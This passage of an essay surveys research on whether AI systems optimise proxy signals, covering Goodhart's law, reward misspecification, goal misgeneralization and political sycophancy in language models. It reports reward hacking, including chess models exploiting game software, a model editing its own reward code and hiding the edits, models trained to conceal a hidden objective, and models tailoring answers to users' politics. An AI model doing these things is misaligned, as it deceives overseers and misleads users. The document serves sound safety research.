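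If the funder still decides to exclude prestige, the benchmark becomes the best predictor that doesn't use it. Excluding prestige raises the average squared error from 0.33 to 0.50 with the noisier merit reading, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 when the noise in that reading falls to 0.25.

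## From depending on a signal to optimising it

According to premise P4, a system that puts too much weight on a signal most likely does so because it optimises that signal. Suppose the funder's system keeps recommending the addition of a famous partner in name only. It might be applying a rule of thumb learned from old proposals, where those with famous partners tended to succeed. The funder might have trained it on an objective that rewards fame, such as the votes of panels that liked famous names. Or the system might plan, by predicting how much prestige each revision would bring and choosing the one that brings the most.

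These explanations can overlap. Training on an objective that rewards fame could produce a system that follows a rule or one that plans, so knowing the objective isn't enough to determine what the system does. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) criticises the common belief that training produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. Finite data, limited model size and imperfect training all leave gaps between the objective and what the model learns. In one of the paper's examples, a vision model learns an unintended association between insects and foliage, and may miss an insect on an unusual background.

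### Why choices don't reveal the objective

Inferring an objective from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, that would make the observed choices the best ones. A basic difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) identified in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

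Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which choice is best. Some candidate rewards are silly. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every choice equally good. The troublesome candidates agree in the observed cases but differ elsewhere. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that two reward functions may produce identical outputs during a language model's training but encourage very different behaviour once conditions change.

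Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing an agent in sufficiently different environments is enough to recover its reward function, up to a constant, if the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. *Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the set of possible rewards by concentrating on pairs of responses that a reward model gets wrong or is uncertain about.

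Much of this work assumes that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a system that always recommends the famous partner could have any of these combinations:

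| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Prestige | Chooses the revision that brings the most prestige |
| Successful research | Wrongly treats famous partners as the best route to success |
| Avoiding prestige | Chooses the worst revision by its own reward |
| None | Recommends famous partners whatever the reward is |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. A program that describes a sensible combination of planner and reward needs only a small addition to describe its reverse, with the opposite reward and a planner that minimises it. The combination with no reward is also about as simple as any explanation can be, because it only restates the behaviour. The argument depends on what counts as a reasonable measure of simplicity, since someone could design a computer language in which their favourite explanation is the shortest. They conclude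 that observers need "normative assumptions" about goals and mistakes that observation can't supply. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The theorem covers only what can be inferred from behaviour, but an auditor of a trained system can often find out more. Suppose the system correctly predicts that a larger sample would help a study and a nominal partner would not, but it still recommends the partner. A mistaken belief about partners is then a poor explanation. The system may be optimising prestige, but it may also be failing to apply what it knows. Several of the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested failed in this way with sources' records.

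An agent's beliefs are also hard to infer from what it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its model of the world, and therefore about what it would do after a change. *Causal methods* suggests describing all the rewards consistent with the evidence instead of choosing one. Four kinds of test can narrow that set, although each positive result has another possible explanation.

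| Test | Result that supports optimisation of the signal | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the signal from the target | Choices follow the signal | A habit learned when the two went together |
| Optimise harder | Signal rises while the target falls | Training damaged performance in some other way |
| Offer new ways to raise the signal | System finds and uses them | It mistook them for ways to serve the target |
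| Examine training data and internal states | Training rewarded the signal, and a representation of it guides choices | The representation serves a fixed rule |

### When the signal and the target come apart

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind, published in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

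Nobody could have predicted this from watching the agent succeed in training, because looking for the coin and heading for the end led to the same actions there. The agent got its reward only for the coin, as intended, so excess weight on a signal doesn't show that the training objective was wrong. The test also didn't establish that the agent planned to reach the end, because a habit of running right would have looked much the same.

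In another of their games, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Picking up every key had been a good rule while keys were scarce, but someone who saw only the second stage might think that the agent valued keys for their own sake.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun problem by moving the coin in only 2% of training levels, but rare examples may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) showed that training for the highest average reward can leave the wrong goal in place, because failures on rare levels hardly lower the average. In the paper's grid-world experiments, methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls furthest short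 of the best possible reward were more robust, though they didn't always succeed.

Divergence tests are also less reliable when a system can recognise them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for inferring objectives usually assume the agent doesn't adapt to being observed. If it does, a finite set of tests may be unable to distinguish an agent with the intended objective from one that only behaves well when tested.

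### Optimising harder

Another approach is to increase the optimisation pressure by using larger models, training for longer or selecting from more candidates. If the system is optimising a proxy, the proxy should rise, and the target may eventually fall.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed reward functions for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In one traffic task, a program controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true aim was to shorten commutes, but the program was rewarded for high average speed. Small models merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving and raised the average speed. The stopped cars never arrived, so the average commute became much longer.

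The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases, behaviour changed abruptly at some model size, as it did on the ramp. A test of the small traffic model would therefore have suggested that it served commuters well, even though it had the same training objective as the large one. The true reward did not fall for the other four proxies, so a system can pass this test and still be maximising a proxy.

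Pan and colleagues knew what the agents were rewarded for because they had written the reward functions. An auditor who doesn't know what a system was rewarded for must work out why the target fell. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on surface features of its answers improved on those features but became less accurate on 84 held-out cases. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to the model optimising correctly for the wrong objective. It includes a proof that the best policy is never to commit to an answer if the reward is for surface features and there is no penalty for withholding an answer.

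The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have learned to write longer responses and run out of room. The share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points, which accounts for the entire loss of accuracy, and responses grew until they reached the length limit. Among the few cases the model did answer, accuracy rose by about 10 points. Repeating the test with a higher length limit would help to distinguish these explanations.

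An auditor can also increase optimisation pressure without retraining anything. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so raising n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. Searching for better prompts has a similar effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a case from Wahi (2026) in which a model's reasons were scored on how well they matched the expected ones. A changed prompt raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the model to mimic the expected wording, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

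### Must a correlated proxy eventually cause harm?

How much the pressure test can show depends on whether maximising a proxy always harms the target eventually. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Several papers from 2024 to 2026 examine when this is true, and they reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about errors and define harm differently.

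In a simple model, each score is the goal plus an error. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The table shows what happens as someone selects more strictly on the score.

| Cases selected | Correlation of score and goal among them | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 10% by score | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% by score | 0.30 | 1.88 |

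The measure gets worse at distinguishing the remaining cases, but selecting on it keeps paying off. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign. They also let the goal and the error depend on each other. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the average goal among cases with a score of m is

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

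when both have a mean of zero. Since a + c is the covariance of the goal and the score, this average rises with the score whenever the two correlate positively. With jointly normal variables, then, selecting on a positively correlated proxy never lowers the average goal, however strict the selection.

The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For example, suppose true quality varies by about 10 points, and 1 proposal in 1,000 has a data-entry error that adds a random amount of up to 10,000 points. Among 100 proposals there is probably no such error, and a good proposal gets the top score. Among 10,000 there are about ten, and the proposal with the largest error almost certainly gets the top score, even though its quality is about average.

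El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found a similar pattern when the goal is bounded and the error follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal first rises and then falls, and the score correlates negatively with the goal among the top cases. They call this a strong Goodhart's law because further optimisation is harmful. But if the errors are independent, further optimisation in examples like these only loses earlier gains, and the top-scoring case is on average no worse than one chosen at random.

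The result can be worse than that only if large errors tend to go with bad outcomes. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the usual lesson about tails. So how errors relate to the goal can matter as much as how large they get.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what this means for language models trained with a reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, weakening the penalty can increase usefulness without limit. They also examined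 the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is moderately reassuring, but they measured rewards, not errors, and they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences omits many things and errors could grow in any of them. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one.

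Optimising a proxy can cause harm even without errors, because improving what it measures may use up resources that other things need. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that if everything valuable requires resources, maximising a proxy eventually drives whatever it omits to the lowest possible level. In Neth's example, the value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, and the best world the available resources allow has about 3.32 units of each. Maximising happiness alone leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it starts with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each.

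Neth therefore proposes a condition that refers to the starting point. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both hold, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse, though the theorem doesn't establish how soon.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also measure harm against a starting point. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving, and they say that reward hacking has occurred if maximising the proxy gives a worse true reward than that behaviour did. Reward hacking occurred in all four of their realistic settings, which included traffic and language-model training. When they added a penalty for straying from the ordinary behaviour, optimising the proxy in the same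 settings gave a better true reward than that behaviour did. They also proved that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes tends to cause catastrophe unless its designer provides an impractically large amount of information about what they want. One condition is that maximising an arbitrary reward would be far worse than acting at random. For example, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world if it pursued a random objective, but would fall over if it moved at random. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces good results.

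Even summaries of the same result can disagree. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a rise and then a fall in true reward as inevitable for a broad class of methods such as best-of-n sampling. *Optimizing the Score* discusses what appears to be the same work, by Khalaf and colleagues, but also lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as possibilities. It also gives a counterexample to any general rule. A reward model that scores every answer 5 points too high is inaccurate, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting more strongly on its scores can't reduce true reward.

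Maximising an imperfect proxy can therefore help or harm the target, even when the two are positively correlated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches the same position and recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. For an auditor, a falling target is useful evidence that something is optimising a proxy, but a target that keeps rising is only weak evidence against it.

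### Does the system change the signal itself?

The target can also fall when the system isn't optimising the signal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law, with different implications for P4.

In the regressional form, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for noise. The chosen proposals will be worse, on average, than their scores indicate, but random error is enough to explain that. The extremal form occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range no longer holds outside it. A rule of thumb that favours famous partners might work when proposals have one or two of them and fail when they have 40.

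In the adversarial form, someone else exploits the measure, for example when applicants buy famous affiliations. The failure is then evidence about the applicants' aims, not about what the model optimises.

The causal form is most relevant to P4, because it involves an intervention that breaks the link between measure and goal. If the system itself raises the measure without improving the goal, it may be pursuing the measure. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that such failures can also come from mistaken beliefs about causes. A system that wrongly thinks nominal partners improve research would add them even if it were pursuing good research.

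A good test therefore lets the system raise the signal in a way that training never rewarded and that clearly doesn't help the target. The funder could give its system access to the table that lists which institutions count as famous. Adding an obscure university to the table improves no research, and a rule such as "recommend famous partners" wouldn't lead the system to do it. If the system edits the table, and finds another way to raise the prestige score when the funder locks the table, planning becomes a much better explanation than a learned rule. The funder should also offer equally easy edits that don't affect prestige, to check whether the system simply edits whatever it can.

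Some agents exploit such opportunities. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some used a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level. These agents had practised in the same game, so they could have found the bug by trial and error and repeated it without any plan. In a more telling example cited by Maier and colleagues, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were told to beat a chess engine. Once they had inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. However, the instruction to win is ambiguous, and a model might take it to allow this.

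*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a language model that learns easy exploits will go on to harder ones. The model was trained on tasks where it could earn reward by flattering users or falsifying a checklist, then given a task where it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of these it also altered tests that could have exposed the change. A model without the earlier training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training on the easier tasks seems to have taught the model something more general than those particular exploits, though such a low rate hardly suggests that it consistently plans to maximise reward.

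### Looking inside and at the training data

An auditor who can examine how developers trained a system may have less need to infer its objective from behaviour. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) describes a method between these two approaches. The method gives a language model samples of another model's responses from successive stages of training and prompts it to name the objectives that the other model seems to be optimising. Each proposed objective must show a clear trend across the stages. The trend is a useful clue to what the training rewarded, but it can also be a side effect, as when answers get longer because the training rewarded detail.

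In 2025, a team led by Anthropic tested how well people could find an objective deliberately hidden in a language model (Marks, Treutlein et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). The team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

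The model also exploited a handful of biases that it had read about but that they had not trained it to exploit. Separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, would not easily explain this. The model seems to have learned something closer to "do what reward models like" and combined it with what it had read. This is much better evidence of an objective than any single excess weight, although it doesn't show that the model searches possible answers for the one with the highest expected reward.

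Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, used prompts designed to get round the concealment, and applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

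Because only one team was in that position, the comparison can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck. The task was also easier than many real ones would be, because the training data included documents that explicitly described the biases. If a model had learned to favour prestige from millions of slightly biased human ratings, there would be no such document.

### "X is not about Y"

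The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar inference about human institutions. Hanson's slogans include "Medicine isn't about Health" and "School isn't about Learning". In each case, people's behaviour doesn't fit the activity's stated purpose well, and Hanson concludes that they have another motive, often status. Hanson and Kevin Simler developed the idea at length in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). In the terms of this argument, the institution is the decision system, the official purpose is the target, and status is the signal.

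Hanson's argument about medicine relies partly on the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans in the 1970s. Families with free care used considerably more care than families who paid part of the cost, but on average their health was hardly any better. Hanson suggests that people provide and buy medical care partly to show that they care about one another.

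The RAND experiment is good evidence that people buy some care that does little for their health, but much weaker evidence of why they buy it. Patients and doctors might sincerely want health but misjudge which care is useful. An average can also hide real benefits, as it did in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of heart tests. In the RAND experiment, free care improved blood pressure among poorer patients with hypertension.

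An institution can also drift towards a proxy without anyone planning it, consciously or otherwise. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat when these were a fair guide to nourishment. Food companies that sell what tastes best grow faster than their competitors, so food becomes better at pleasing people than at nourishing them, even if every cook and customer wants it to be healthy. The competition works like training on an objective that rewards the signal, in this case taste.

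*The Futility of Status and Signalling*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Ape in the coat, objects that status can explain any behaviour. People who buy luxury goods are supposedly signalling status, and people who don't are "counter-signalling", or showing that they don't need to. The essay compares this with phlogiston, the substance chemists once used to explain both why things burn and why they stop burning. Status explanations are also a human example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an observer who can revise the theory of how people pursue status after every observation can attribute any behaviour to the same motive.

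A reader replied that explaining behaviour as status-seeking does lead to predictions. Someone who wants status should be annoyed when a manager presents their idea without crediting them, and a person who never minds this is probably not seeking status. The essayist accepted this for the claim that status is one motive among several, and said that the objection was to the claim that all behaviour is status-seeking.

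We can test the modest claim as we would test a claim about a trained system, by separating the signal from the target. If people buy medical care partly to show concern, they should spend less on it when nobody else will know, even if the expected health benefit is the same. If they spend just as much, that counts against Hanson's explanation. A defender could then propose that they are showing concern to themselves, but this would make the theory harder to test.

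## What political and social signals in outputs reveal

People often suspect that a language model or a social media feed favours a political side, or gives users what wins their approval. The argument from mismatched weights is harder to apply here than to grant proposals because people disagree about the target. A funder can wait to see whether a finding replicates, but there is no similar check for whether taxes should be higher.

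### Reward models trained only on truth

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then tested whether the models also favoured one political side. They used four datasets: claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on each dataset. They then tested the models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs, with instructions to keep the two statements similar in style and length.

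The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. The combinations share the same test statements and pretraining data, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be. If they were independent and equally likely to lean either way, at least 11 would lean left only about 0.3% of the time. Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

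Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of the questions designed to elicit falsehoods and in less than 1% of the other truthfulness datasets, and removed it before training. They also tested whether style could explain the models' political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negations, for example, a model could learn to give statements with negations lower scores. To check for this, they trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. Its lean resembled that of the larger models on the GPT-4 and Gemini facts, so style may explain the result there. It did not on the other three datasets, but such a simple model can't detect subtler features such as tone.

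The lean also varied by topic. The table shows the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated by combining the terms of Fulay and colleagues' regression. The two groups of models use different scales, so the sizes of these differences are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Truth-trained models | Preference-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |
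| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Education | +0.02 | −0.41 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |

A model that had learned a general rule to favour the left would not prefer right-leaning statements about the death penalty.

### Where the lean could come from

Truth may correlate with politics on some questions. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs involve a checkable claim, and the left-leaning statement is the true one in 14 of them. The other 80 pairs only express values. A perfect judge of truth that gives 1 to true statements, 0 to false ones and 0.5 to value statements would give left-leaning statements an average of 0.54 and right-leaning ones 0.46, and that gap would be warranted. This could explain some of the lean on climate change, where rejection of the scientific consensus is more common on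 the right. It is a poor explanation for the lean on labour unions, where the truth-trained models leaned furthest left and the disagreement is largely about values and interests.

The lean could also come from pretraining. If left-leaning positions tend to appear in the same kinds of documents as established facts in Pythia's pretraining text, training a model to favour facts could also make it favour those positions. Larger models learn more such associations, which could explain why the lean grows with model size. However, Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and others, which found that language models tend to lean further right before fine-tuning than after it.

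The test statements are another possible source, because a language model wrote all of them and may have phrased the left-leaning ones more like textbook sentences. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements can carry the biases of the model that wrote them.

Finally, a reward model may lean left because it learned to predict approval. This is plausible for the three preference-trained models, because human raters may have rewarded opinions they shared. It is an unlikely explanation for the truth-trained models, whose labels recorded whether an answer was correct, not whether anyone liked it. A model can therefore lean left without learning to predict approval, so a left lean in a preference-trained model is weak evidence that it tracks its raters' politics.

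Sorting the pairs by whether they contain a checkable claim would help separate these explanations. If the lean disappeared among pure value statements, differences in accuracy would be the most likely cause. If it remained, researchers could repeat the test with statements written by people from each side to see how much of the lean came from GPT-3.5's phrasing.

The main obstacle to a stronger conclusion is P2, the premise that the benchmark weights describe the intended target. A reward model has to score every statement it receives, including "Workers deserve stronger unions", which no dataset can label true or false. Setting the benchmark weight of political lean at zero applies a standard of even-handedness, which truthfulness data can't show to be correct. Zero may also be wrong for pairs that contain factual claims. The study therefore shows that scores correlate with political lean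 and depend on something that differs between the two sides' statements, but it doesn't establish excess weight or optimisation.

### Should truth be politically balanced?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that developers should expect a left lean and not treat it as a defect. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, all central concerns of progressive ethics. Honesty means following the best evidence, which contradicts climate change denial and the claim that vaccines don't work, both more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who want to remove the lean are in effect arguing against alignment.

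The argument is strongest on questions of fact. If the evidence favours one side, a model that scored both sides equally would be less truthful. But concluding that a political lean is inevitable requires several further steps, and each is open to objection.

Hagendorff acknowledges that conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' guidelines leave these out. The political lean therefore comes partly from the values developers chose, and different guidelines could produce a different lean. A commitment to avoiding harm also doesn't settle most political disputes, because both sides want to prevent harm but disagree about what counts as harm and what causes it. Opponents of abortion believe that it harms a child, for example, and supporters of strict policing believe that leniency harms victims of crime.

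Whether truthful answers lean left or right also depends on which facts come up. Expert opinion contradicts some claims that are more common on the left, such as exaggerated estimates of the dangers of nuclear power. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues to link truthfulness with a left lean, but their truth-trained models leaned right on the death penalty and taxation. Hagendorff also relies on correlations between left-leaning governments and good outcomes, including longer life expectancy in liberal US states. Those states are also richer on average, so wealth is an obvious confounder.

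*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), offers a benchmark that needs no answer key. They define bias as treating comparable topics inconsistently, so a model can express a strong view without being biased. They give a model the same request about two paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and compare the responses. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it wrote a broad critique, but it declined to attack Islam as a whole and instead criticised particular doctrines and movements.

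They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat paired topics alike and to answer substantively. Its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. This suggests that at least some of the asymmetry isn't necessary for a model to be helpful. But these scores don't measure whether the answers were accurate or harmless, so they don't fully answer Hagendorff. The benchmark also assumes that paired topics deserve the same treatment. One pair is Obama and Reagan, whose records differ, and an accurate account could reasonably be harsher on one of them.

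Balance is a poor standard for checkable claims but a reasonable one for values. People have to choose to apply it to values, because factual data can't supply that standard. Many political statements combine checkable claims with values. "We should tax carbon because it warms the planet" contains a claim about physics and a recommendation, and a single score for the sentence can't show which part it reflects.

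### How answers change with the person asking

Hagendorff concedes that many studies of political lean have poor methods, but argues that the lean must be real because so many of them agree. But studies can also agree because they share a flaw. Most of these studies give a model a fixed questionnaire and treat its answers as its political position. Language models are also prone to sycophancy, adapting their answers to the views or identity of the person asking.

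Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much models' answers to political questions depend on who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to three widely used sets of political questions. The main comparison used the 500 Pew Research Center survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. They asked each question with no introduction, then again after a phrase such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and changed nothing else.

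| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models moved to the Republican side. On the Political Compass, a popular 62-item online test, every model except GPT-4o crossed from left of centre to right of centre. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who studies AI changed the share by no more than five points, so the presence of an introduction doesn't by itself explain the shift.

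Törnberg and Schimmel report that answers moved eight times as far to the right as to the left on the scale between the two parties' typical responses. The difference is smaller when measured by the share of questions. The progressive introduction moved that share by 10 to 17 points, and a model that starts at 75% can't rise by more than 25 points.

One suggested explanation for the asymmetry is that models already assume the default asker wants left-leaning answers. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their descriptions. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, they named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one.

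This explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the default lean. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the 30 most divisive questions with the asker introduced as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing homework. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, a retiree should have received clearly different answers. The answers moved 0.032 to the right for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican, and hardly moved for the student. The models may also have named the Democrats' answer as the one the asker wanted because they were about to give it. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these reports as evidence of how a model interprets the prompt, not of what drives its answer.

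A model could also read "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect, but they argue that it doesn't explain all of it, because models that leaned further left by default also shifted further right, with a correlation of 0.80. Part of that correlation is automatic, because they measured the shift from the default score. If the default and new scores were unrelated and varied equally across models, the default lean would still correlate with the shift at 0.71. The automatic part would be smaller if the new scores varied more than the default ones, as the shares in the table do. With only six models, though, the correlation is weak support either way.

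Since the researchers changed the asker's identity themselves, the study firmly establishes that the models' answers depend on it. Whether the models give it too much weight depends on the target. The asker's identity should have no weight if a questionnaire is supposed to measure a model's own position, but it may deserve some if the target is advice that suits the user. The study doesn't establish that the models optimise for approval, because a learned habit of matching the asker would produce the same shifts.

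A single audit score therefore combines the model's default lean, its adjustment to the asker and the mix of questions. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting how much the score changes. They counted 36 items on the Political Compass where agreement is right-leaning and 20 where it is left-leaning, so a respondent who mildly agreed with everything would score 0.26 to the right on a scale from −2 to 2. This imbalance can't have produced the models' lean, because they scored left.

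### A group label or a stated opinion

A user's identity and opinions usually go together, so a model could be responding to either. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated them in an experiment on 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides of a policy question and asked each model to comment on them. The prompts included the user's political group (one of nine), a personal argument for one side, both, or neither. Three language models rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

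All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the user's group even when the user had expressed no opinion. But models that responded more to group labels tended to respond less to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5's ratings for right-leaning and left-leaning groups differed by 15.8 points, yet it moved slightly against users' stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's gap was 4.6 points for group labels and 10.3 for stated opinions. A sycophancy test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi K2.5's shift towards the politics of the user's group.

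These results count against the idea that all such models optimise for the user's approval. A stated opinion is much better evidence than a group label of what a particular user wants to hear, so a system seeking approval should give the opinion more weight. When users labelled "Committed Conservatives" argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. Those models seem to have applied a stereotype, and doing so probably displeased the user. (The ratings are only moderately reliable. In a check of 100 comments with both cues, the language models' average ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.63.)

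For most models, the two cues together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. We would expect this if the models used the label to infer an opinion, since a label adds little once the opinion is known. But models that had already moved close to one end of the scale would show the same pattern.

The two cues also affected the answers differently. With neither cue, 9% of comments left out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 20% with a group label and 28% with a stated opinion. Users may find it harder to notice when a model is adapting to their identity than to their stated opinion, because the comment still looks fairly balanced.

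### Wording, language and scores near the centre

Scores can also change even when the user stays the same. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass to eight open models in 14 languages. They sampled 300 configurations that varied features such as the instructions, answer format and option order. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but language, instructions and answer format all affected the scores considerably. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering also changed its scores.

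A score near the centre can be especially misleading. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the test's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Random answers average out at the exact centre, so a small model that doesn't understand the questions can look like a moderate. But under their formula, random answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis, which goes from −10 to 10, so a single run could easily make a model with no politics look clearly left-wing or right-wing.

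In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered questions on 24 issues, many of them international disputes. Models tended to support the side that spoke the language of the question, and changing the language altered their positions more than arguments or rewording did. Alali and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed each side's views from text in its language. A model might also infer from the language who is asking, as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study seem to have done from a multiple-choice format. Asking in Greek while stating that the user is Turkish would help to distinguish these explanations.

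DeepSeek was the only model whose answers matched the Chinese government's position on all five questions about China. This is a correlation between a model's origin and its answers, so it doesn't show whether Chinese training text or deliberate training caused the match.

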